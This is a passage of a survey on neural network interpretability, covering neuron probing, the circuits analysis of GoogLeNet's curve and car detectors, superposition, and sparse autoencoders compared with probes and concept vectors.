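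Removing either number unit does little harm to accuracy on the easy sentences because other units also encode number, although only that of the most recent noun. The researchers identified ten of these, and removing them together hurt accuracy on easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten. This also helps explain why removing unit 776 hurts accuracy so much on sentences like "The boys near the car greet", where the remaining number signal comes from "car" and favours the wrong verb form.

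The study by Lakretz and colleagues is a strong candidate for a circuit analysis that predates the circuits articles. They identify several features, follow the weights from one to the next and on to the output, and check part of the account by ablation. They also call what they found a "neural circuit". The evidence for the number units is strong, because removing each one has a specific effect that its stored value and outgoing weights explain. Key findings also held in networks trained from other random starting weights.

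The role of unit 1150 is less certain. Removing it along with the other syntax units lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, but removing it alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so other units can probably perform part of its function. A more direct test would cut only the weights from unit 1150 to the gates. The paper also does not explain how unit 1150 detects the span from subject to verb. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), extends the work to sentences in which one such span contains another.

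### Five kinds of neuron analysis

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), by Belinkov and Glass, surveys the analysis of language networks in general and cites the ranking by Dalvi and colleagues. Belinkov and Glass had both worked on that ranking and on the translation study. Three years later, Sajjad and colleagues surveyed neuron-level methods specifically and divided them into five kinds.

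| Kind | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visualization | Karpathy and colleagues colour text by a unit's activation | Subjective, and too slow for a whole network |
| Corpus-based | Mu and Andreas match activations to labels | Treats each neuron separately, so it misses groups |
| Probing-based | Dalvi and colleagues rank by classifier weights | Needs labels, and the classifier may memorize them |
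| Causation-based | Lakretz and colleagues ablate units | There are too many groups of neurons to test them all |
| Miscellaneous | Bau and colleagues match neurons across networks | A person usually has to interpret the results |

Of the five groups, only the causation-based methods link a neuron to the network's predictions. The miscellaneous group includes a textual version of feature visualization, which generates sentences to activate a neuron. Gradient ascent can't do this directly because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a tiny amount, so researchers have had to use approximations.

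The survey also points out that the choice of penalty affects what a probe finds. Radford and colleagues used L1 and found one neuron for sentiment. Lakretz and colleagues used L2 to find their group of syntax units, and Dalvi and colleagues combined the two and found both single neurons and groups. Some of the disagreement over whether language networks store a property locally may therefore come from differences between the probes.

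### Good classifiers and good rankings

A probe's accuracy depends on both the neurons it gets and how well it uses them. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that earlier studies had mixed up the two. Each study ranked neurons with its own classifier and then used the same classifier's accuracy to judge the ranking. Suppose two methods, each tested with both classifiers on its top ten neurons, give these invented results:

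| | Linear classifier | Gaussian classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear method's ranking | 70% | 88% |
| Gaussian method's ranking | 74% | 90% |

With the same classifier, the Gaussian method's ranking is better by only two to four points. The rest of the gap in the usual comparison, between 70% and 90%, comes from the classifier.

Antverg and Belinkov made this comparison with the linear method of Dalvi and colleagues and a 2020 Gaussian method, which assumes that activations are normally distributed. They used a multilingual version of BERT and 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In about half of these, every ranking beat a random order and every reversed ranking did worse than random. In some of the others, the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with the neurons it ranked highest. In still others,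 the opposite happened, because the activations were not normally distributed. The Gaussian classifier also tended to memorize which words had which label.

They added a ranking called Probeless, which needs no classifier. For a property with two values, it ranks each neuron by the difference between its average activations for the two. A neuron that averages 0.5 on present-tense verbs and −0.3 on past-tense verbs scores 0.8.

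Their other criticism was that a probe's ranking shows where a property is decodable, but not where the network uses it. To test use, they moved the top neurons from their average for one value of the property towards their average for the other, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. Zeroing neurons was a poor test in this model, because they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing its predictions. They counted a prediction as a success if it was the same word in a different form, such as "slept" for "sleeps". When they moved the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, 37% of predictions were successes and another 12% were wrong in other ways. Zeroing the same number of neurons produced no successes and changed only 1% of predictions.

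The Gaussian method generally gave the highest probing accuracy but did worst in these interventions, while Probeless usually did best. This is good evidence that the most decodable neurons are not always the most used. Probeless's better result is less convincing, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its average activations, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences. Intervening on the neurons it selects therefore tends to change the activations more than intervening on the same number chosen by another method.

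### One neuron with three meanings

A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the text researchers run through the network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues describe neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and often began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

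To see how common this was, the researchers collected the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, using one dataset at a time. Two people then looked for a pattern in each set of ten. Both found one for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

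Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but in a different way for each dataset. The same problem may have affected the early image experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. People also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

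Some directions in BERT had a consistent relationship with particular words across datasets, but a list of top sentences from one dataset is a poor way to find them. In a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23–30% of word–neuron pairs, where chance would give 1.7%. The same trend appeared in all four datasets for under 2% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce.

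The warning applies directly to the month and tense neurons found in United Nations documents, since nobody checked them on novels or websites. It matters less for the number units of Lakretz and colleagues, who altered the network, measured an effect they had predicted, and confirmed the plural unit's effect on sentences from real text.

In both BERT studies, a neuron is one entry in a layer's output vector. There is less reason to expect meaning in these entries than in units that each pass through a separate non-linear step. This may explain why random directions did as well as neurons, so it is unclear whether the illusion is as strong for other units in a transformer.

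### Probes that may use only a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied units that do pass through such a step, in the feed-forward parts of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They tested more than 100 properties with sparse probes. A sparse probe is a linear classifier trained with the limit

number of non-zero weights ≤ k

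so that with k = 1, it has to rely on a single neuron.

Dalvi and colleagues trained one classifier on all the neurons and ranked them by its weights, so a neuron's position depends on the other neurons available and on the strength of the two penalties. Gurnee and colleagues choose k neurons and train a new classifier on those alone, so the result for k = 1 measures how well a single neuron performs. For small k, they can also prove that their choice fits the training data at least as well as any other set of k neurons that passed an initial filter based on differences between averages. This partly answers Antverg and Belinkov's worry about poor rankings, but the model may still not use the neurons that work best for a probe.

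In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that seemed to detect a two-word phrase such as "social security" almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three of them together could still identify "social security", because all three responded to it but had few other phrases in common. If each neuron outputs 1 for every phrase it responds to, the sum is 3 for "social security" and usually 0 or 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of superposition across neurons found in a real language model.

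One of these early neurons shows how top examples can mislead. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", but it also responds to many other phrases. High probe scores can mislead too. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score.

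The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to a single kind of text, such as French or the programming language Go. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. When the researchers set these neurons to zero while the model ran, its predictions got worse mainly on the matching kind of text. But they warn that it is almost impossible to rule out that such a neuron also responds to something very rare.

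Removing one neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has more than 40 times as many neurons. The largest model may spread its information about French over many more neurons, or it may be better at recovering the language from the surrounding words. Zeroing one neuron at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Removing small groups of neurons across many layers at once, as *Do LLMs "Feel"?* did for emotions, may be more informative in large models.

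## The circuits work on curve and car detectors

Lakretz and colleagues traced the weights between a few units of a language model in 2019. The following March, a team at OpenAI set out to do the same for a whole image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened a series of articles in *Distill* with three claims about neural networks, which they described as speculative:

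- Features are the basic building blocks of a network, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

A feature here means a number that the network computes from its input, in practice usually the activation of a single unit. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. If two features each sit on one unit, the weight between them is a number stored in the network. If they are directions, n₁ in one layer and n₂ in the next, the weight between them is

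n₁ W n₂ᵀ

where W is the table of weights from each unit of the first layer to each unit of the second. Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3). A feature on the first unit alone, n₁ = (1, 0), has a weight of 2 to the first unit of the next layer. A feature spread over both units, n₁ = (1, 1), has a weight of 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who reads the weights of single units when the features are really spread out will get the wrong numbers.

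Researchers often looked at the first-layer weights of an image network but rarely at the weights in later layers. Olah (2020) explained why in the conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. First-layer weights apply to pixels, so a reader can interpret them directly. A weight in a later layer connects two units, and a reader can't interpret it without knowing what those units respond to. Olah's team therefore studied the units of GoogLeNet first, and often used a unit's feature visualization as its name.

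### Seven arguments about curve units

GoogLeNet's mixed3b layer has ten units that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues chose them as a test case because curves lie between the features that most researchers accept, such as edges, and those that many doubt, such as ears and faces. They gave seven arguments that these units detect curves.

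| Argument | Finding for the curve units | Use before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images made to excite a unit show curves | Since 2009 |
| Dataset examples | The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at its angle, and weaker ones contain imperfect curves | Common |
| Synthetic images | Drawn curves excite a unit near its preferred angle, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect | Standard in neuroscience, and tried on network units |
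| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit stops responding and the next one starts | Standard in neuroscience |
| Incoming weights | The weights from earlier units spell out a way to detect curves | In a language model (Lakretz and colleagues) |
| Later use | Units for circles, spirals and solid shapes draw on the curve units | In a language model (Lakretz and colleagues) |
| Hand-written weights | Weights set by hand reproduce much of the units' behaviour | None in the work described so far |

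The first four arguments concern what the units respond to, and none of them was new. Olah and colleagues credit the use of dataset examples, synthetic images and tuning curves to visual neuroscience. They were also not the first to use such stimuli on artificial networks. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* had already tested a network with shapes from experiments on V4, an area of the visual cortex, and found that a model of how V4 cells respond to curvature also described some of the network's units well.

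In follow-up work, the team examined one of the ten units more closely. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. He labelled each image as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing the wrong way or something unrelated. When the unit was strongly active, the image almost always contained a suitable curve. But the unit is rarely strongly active. Its activation is above zero in only about 11% of cases, and even then it is usually small.

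Whether this unit counts as a curve detector depends on how much its weak activations matter. The team weighted each activation by how often it occurs, so that a hundred images with an activation of 1 count as much as two images with an activation of 50. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's total activity. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, because pictures of the earlier units that had excited the detector often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because those earlier units mostly respond to lines and curves, so a picture of what they respond to would probably contain curves anyway.

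Drawn curves gave cleaner results, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. But barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the units detect curves well even though their responses are unstable.

### How the weights build a curve

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explained how the network builds its curve units. As Rohin Shah of DeepMind summarized it in the Alignment Newsletter, the earliest layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. These feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and small "early curve" units. The line detectors and early curve units then combine to form the full curve units.

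GoogLeNet connects an early curve unit to a full curve unit through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each position in the local patch. When the two units prefer the same angle, the positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it, so a short piece of curve running in the right direction at any point on the arc raises the full unit's activation. The weights along the arc are negative when the two units prefer opposite angles.

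A made-up unit with only three positions works similarly. It detects an arch, which rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right. The unit adds 2 for each piece with the expected slope, subtracts 1 for each piece with another slope, and then subtracts 3 from the total. Its ReLU turns a negative result into zero.

| Picture | Left | Middle | Right | Total after subtracting 3 | Activation |
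|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +2 | +2 | +2 | 3 | 3 |
| Arch with the right end hidden | +2 | +2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat line | −1 | +2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Bowl | −1 | +2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

A bowl and an arch are both flat in the middle, so a line detector at that position responds the same way to both. The early curve units, in the layer before mixed3b, respond to the direction of the bend, but they still respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees. The full curve units in mixed3b don't, as one would expect if early units of the opposite angle inhibit them.

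The ten curve units all follow this pattern, each with its weights rotated to a different angle, so a reader who understands one understands the others. Many of the earlier units have similar symmetry, which the Alignment Newsletter estimates cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

The way Olah and colleagues read the weights can misstate how one unit affects another. Many of these units lie in branches that first reduce the number of channels, then apply a ReLU, and then apply the larger filter. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU between them, a shortcut they acknowledge. Suppose the first weight is −1 and the second is −2. Their product is +2, which suggests excitation. But if the earlier unit has an activation of 1 and nothing else contributes, the middle step gives ReLU(−1) = 0, and the later unit receives nothing. An independent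 check on the reading is therefore desirable, and the most direct one is to build the circuit and run it.

### A program that fills in the weights

Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, producing artificial curve detectors without any training. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he chose the values without looking at the original network, and the result had around 50,000 parameters.

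Cammarata and colleagues then showed the same drawn curves to both sets of units. The artificial units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and angles, but handled colours and textures less well, which the natural units largely ignore. So the program captures the central method for detecting a curve, but not everything that makes it work on a cluttered photograph. Some of the rest may be in the many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues say they don't understand.

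Matching output alone would not prove that GoogLeNet works this way, because two programs can give the same answers by different steps, but the team had also found the same pattern in the network's weights. Earlier work rarely applied a test this demanding. A probe can succeed, or a unit can pass the network dissection threshold, even when no one can say how the network computes the property.

The team tested another circuit, for dog heads, in a different way, by removing one of its units. Over several layers, GoogLeNet has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later units take positive input from both, so they respond to a head facing either way. A cruder mechanism was possible, such as a unit that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. When the team removed the unit for heads and necks facing right, the network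 misclassified animals facing right. This is convincing because damage to a generally useful unit should affect animals facing both ways.

### Cars stored on dog units

In a later layer, mixed4c, GoogLeNet has a unit that detects cars. It receives positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its patch and from wheel detectors in the lower part, so wheels above windows would excite it much less than a car would.

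In the next layer, the car unit connects most strongly to a number of units that mainly detect dogs, rather than to another car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. For example, one unit might respond to long-snouted dogs and cars, and another to floppy-eared dogs and cars. A car excites both, while most dogs excite only one, so a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs. This fails for pictures that excite both units for another reason, such as a picture of both kinds of dog.

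The dog units that also respond to cars are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues' main example is another GoogLeNet unit, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualization produces eyes and whiskers in some images and shiny bodywork in others, which suggests that the unit isn't responding to a property that cat faces and car fronts share, such as two round shapes side by side. A polysemantic unit differs from the dog-head unit, which responds to two views of the same thing.

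The 2017 feature visualization article had already shown the unit for cats and cars. The car circuit adds a clue to how such units arise. The network had a clean car unit one layer earlier and then mixed its signal with others, which suggests that the mixed unit did not arise because the network was unable to separate cars from dogs.

Polysemantic units make a network's weights much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, of which perhaps only one is useful and the rest are side effects. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic units a major challenge for their project. They hoped to "unfold" a network into pure features, or to train networks without such units, but had no method for either. Their first claim was that features are directions, but in practice they mostly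 studied single units.

### What was new in 2020

Olah and colleagues say that others had already suggested their first and third claims. The first, that units or directions have meanings, goes back at least to the object detectors that Zhou and colleagues found in 2014. The third is that separately trained networks learn the same features, which Li and colleagues studied in 2015 under the name "convergent learning". Anthony Bau and colleagues later used this idea to rank the neurons of translation networks.

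These studies matched units by how strongly their activations correlate. Olah and colleagues object that correlated units need not represent the same feature. A unit for fur in one network and a unit for dogs' bodies in another would often be active on the same photographs. To show that a feature is universal, they would want to identify it in each network, then show that similar weights build it from similar parts.

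They had not done this. They had found curve detectors in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and some early features in networks trained on Places. This evidence, which they called "anecdotal", covers a couple of simple features from early layers and doesn't show that the circuits behind them match. A car detector might look similar in two networks but depend on wheels in one and roads in the other.

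The second claim has a better case for being new. In image classifiers, researchers had ablated units and measured the damage, but they had not explained how the weights beyond the first layer produce a unit's response. The curve work explained this from the pixels through five layers, and tested the explanation by writing the weights from scratch. Lakretz and colleagues had come close in their LSTM, but their account covers only a few units and doesn't explain how the syntax unit gets its signal.

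### Chosen examples in one network

A network has so many connections that some will look meaningful by chance. Two layers with 300 units each have 90,000 connections between them. If one in a thousand looked meaningful by chance, a researcher would have 90 to choose from. *Zoom In* presents three circuits that the team selected, but does not report how many others they examined or how often they failed to find a pattern.

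The experiment by Borowski and colleagues suggests that the published units are not unusually easy to interpret, but it did not test circuits. The hand-written weights are evidence that the curve circuit result was not luck, and the removal test provides some evidence of this for the dog-head circuit. *Zoom In* supports the car circuit only with visualizations and a reading of the weights, so the car circuit deserves less confidence.

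The method can turn up unexpected features, despite a related worry that it works only for those people already expect to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the series, describes fifteen units in the layer before mixed3b that surprised the team. They respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth, coarse patterns on the other. Olah and colleagues think these units help to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Although unexpected, the feature is still simple to describe once someone has noticed it.

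In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's 10,000 or so units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. These figures rest on the team's own judgement of what counts as understanding. He also said that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network, and proposed fully understanding GoogLeNet as a challenge. The team expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. The Alignment Newsletter, which is enthusiastic about the curve results, notes that the 50,000 parameters involved are far fewer than the billions in a large language model.

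Olah and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their research was too qualitative to be scientific. They answered by comparing it to early work with the microscope. By their account, the microscope attracted little scientific interest for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was enormously important, even though it was a qualitative result.

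This shows that qualitative findings can be important, but not that these ones are correct. *Zoom In* itself opens with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and the third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues' better answer is that claims about small circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. The curve and dog-head circuits were each tested in roughly this way, and the same standard could apply to any circuit proposed later.

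### Vision circuits since then

Some later work studied GoogLeNet again using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied them to the early layers and corrected the account of the curve units. The measured responses of these units leave some angles uncovered, although *Zoom In* describes them as covering the full circle. The original team thought that "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different angles, helped to fill the gaps. Gorton found directions that respond to single curves at several of the missing angles. No single unit corresponds to these directions, so studying individual units could not have revealed them.

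Gorton's autoencoder also split a double curve unit into three main features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When she trained new autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew. This suggests that the double feature was a flaw in the autoencoder rather than a real feature of the network. She describes the work as a very early report, based on examples that she believes are typical but did not check systematically.

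Gorton improved the list of features but did not work out new circuits. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread across layers. It concludes that more work is needed to understand the whole network, so Olah's challenge was still open five years after *Zoom In*.

Other researchers have tried to replace the months of manual work. *EXP-CAM* (2025) describes manual inspection as the limit on early circuit studies. It cites 2024 work by Rajaram and colleagues, who automatically extracted the parts of vision models that recognize a concept and changed predictions by editing them. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* prunes AlexNet separately for each of its 1,000 classes. For a typical class, a circuit with 5% of the connections keeps 85% of the original score on a measure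 of how well it can stand in for the full network. Pruning identifies which connections matter for a class, but not what they compute.

The closest recent attempt to read a network's general knowledge from weights is by Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. For each network they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute that imitates some of the network's computations using features that are rarely active. They then calculated the weight w between each pair of features and multiplied it by the share of cases in which both are active:

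ŵ = P(both active) × w

A weight of 10 between features that are active together 1% of the time becomes 0.1, while a weight of 1 between features that are active together half the time becomes 0.5. Chen and colleagues needed this step because many features had large weights between them but were seldom active together. To check the result, they took 50 ImageNet classes and held the ten most strongly connected concepts for each class at their average activation. Accuracy fell as follows:

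| Network | Nothing removed | Random concepts | Chosen by raw weight | Chosen by joint activity | Chosen by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 48% | 50% | 22% |
| DINO (trained without labels) | 76% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 62% |
| Transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 70% | 66% | 60% | 62% | 44% |

Raw weights do better than random choice, so they carry some information about what the network uses. But they do much worse than the combination, which requires running the network on images. Chen and colleagues call their circuits "input-invariant", which is only partly right, since a different set of images would give different values of ŵ. The weights also belong to the transcoder rather than the network. The work on the curve circuit differed in both respects, because the team read the network's own weights directly.

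However, the method scales to features that the 2020 team didn't reach, and some of its results look similar to that team's. For a photograph of a school bus, the circuit runs from colours and textures to wheels and windows, and then to "working vehicle" and "school bus". Chen and colleagues also used their circuits to improve a classifier that confused water birds on land with land birds. Holding the background features at their average raised its accuracy on those pictures from 48% to 71%, while doing the same to random active features lowered it to 22%. They acknowledge that the transcoder reflects attention only indirectly and that the circuits don't fully capture cause and effect. A person still has to name each concept by looking at the images that activate it most.

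## Sparse autoencoder features set against probes and concept vectors

Olah later moved to Anthropic, where he and others studied how polysemantic units could arise and then trained a second network to separate them into individual features.

### Three features on two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when a layer stores more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and must store three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

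d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. Any two of the three directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two. A ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

| Active features (each at 1) | Activations | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
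| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The ReLU removes all the interference when one feature is active. With two active, the readings are half what they should be, and with three, they are zero. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features rarely occur together. If features are active independently of one another, an active feature coincides with another about 2% of the time when each is active on 1% of inputs, and 75% of the time when each is active on half.

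Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of differing importance in a two-dimensional layer. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a dot product of +0.31, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove, so the network either makes some error or subtracts a threshold first.

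Large layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Elhage and colleagues credit the idea of superposition to earlier interpretability papers, research on distributed codes in neuroscience, and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. Their contribution was to show superposition happening and to work out when it does. They wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found a year later are evidence that real language models do something similar.

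### Learning directions without labels

If a layer stores features in this way, it should be possible to work out their directions from a large collection of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this. In its simplest form, which *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) sets out, it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

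where h is the list of activations, f is a longer list of feature values, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h from them. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimizes

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty that picked out the sentiment neuron, applied here to feature values instead of a classifier's weights. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) equal both d₁ and 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ + 0.5d₃. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the feature values add up to 1 in the first and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which uses only one feature. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest feature values for each input.

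A concept vector is also a direction in a layer, but researchers obtain it differently.

| | Concept vector | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples with and without one concept | Any inputs, without labels |
| Goal of training | Separate the two sets | Rebuild activations from few directions |
| Result | One direction | Thousands of directions or more |
| Name | The user picks it beforehand | A person or model supplies it afterwards |

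*Discover-then-Name* (2024) first trains an autoencoder on image features from CLIP, a model that matches images with words, and then names the resulting directions using CLIP's own representations of a large vocabulary. For language models, researchers usually show another language model some texts on which a feature is high and some on which it is low, and ask what the first group has in common. They then check how well the answer predicts the feature's values on other texts. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) points out that key work on such automatic explanations, including network dissection, explained ordinary neurons. The weaknesses of that work, such as labels that are too broad, therefore carry over to autoencoder features.

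### From word vectors to language models

Sparse coding is much older than its use on language models. In 1996, Olshausen and Field used it to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to the patterns they do. Peng and colleagues trace the L1 version of the sparse autoencoder to a 2011 paper by Coates and Ng, and the version that keeps the K largest values to a 2014 paper by Makhzani and Frey. These early autoencoders worked directly on images and learned features such as edges.

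Language researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues published *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, where "overcomplete" means that the new vectors have more entries than the old ones. In 2018, Arora and colleagues studied words with several senses. The vector for "tie" might combine a direction for clothing with one for drawn matches, which is another form of the polysemantic unit problem. The same year, Subramanian and colleagues presented SPINE ("sparse interpretable neural embeddings"). Later papers on sparse autoencoders cite this work. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) cites Faruqui and colleagues, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites SPINE.

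Unlike static word vectors, a transformer's activations depend on context, and an experimenter can change them while the model runs. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to a transformer's activations and read the top tokens for each direction by hand. Two groups then used autoencoders to do this in autumn 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues call the task "equivalent to the well-known problem of sparse dictionary learning" and cite Yun and colleagues as well as Olshausen and Field.

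The other group, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They decomposed its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits. Activating either feature made the model produce text of that kind. The paper also reports that features from different models resembled one another more than they resembled their own models' neurons.

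The number of features depends on the size of the autoencoder. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged theirs from 512 features to over 131,000, the base64 feature split into three more specific ones. Researchers set the breadth of a concept vector through the examples they choose, but they influence the breadth of autoencoder features indirectly, through the autoencoder's size and the strength of its sparsity penalty.

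By 2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to commercial models, and Anthropic had released a chatbot with one feature amplified so that it brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. Few of these studies measured whether a probe or a concept vector would have worked as well.

### Steering and detection on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with probes and concept vectors on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. The 500 concepts per layer came from the published labels of autoencoder features, so each had a feature that was supposed to match it. For every concept, a language model wrote 144 training texts, half of them containing the concept. The test texts included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

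For detection, they measured the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. For steering, they added each method's direction to the activations while the model followed ordinary instructions. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and they took the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so an answer that mentions the concept and ignores the question scores nothing. These are the averages over the four layers:

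| Method | Detection | Steering | Steering wins against autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
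| Word counts | 0.914 | – | – |

For detection, the labelled feature did far worse than the two simplest supervised methods. But selecting the feature using the training texts instead of its label raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. So the autoencoder often contained a suitable feature, and the published label pointed to a different one. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to labels that describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. The score for word counts, which use no language model, also shows that most of the concepts in these texts can be detected from vocabulary alone.

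Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The linear probe is a clearer example, since it was almost the best method for detection but steered worse than the autoencoder. The difference of averages beat the autoencoder on both tasks, but its lead in steering was small compared with how far both trailed a plain prompt. The autoencoders were at a disadvantage on the smaller model, because Wu and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the original model to steer a version later trained to follow instructions.

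Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, the autoencoders came close to the LoRA result on the same benchmark. This large improvement suggests that AxBench measured the quality of the labels as much as that of the directions. But the supervised procedure gives up the main convenience of autoencoders, because someone has to supply examples of the concept, as for a concept vector.

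### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether probes work better on autoencoder features than on activations. The features are computed from the activations, so they cannot contain any extra information, but they might still help when data are poor. A probe with thousands of inputs and 20 examples can easily fit a coincidence, and a probe limited to a few meaningful features might avoid this.

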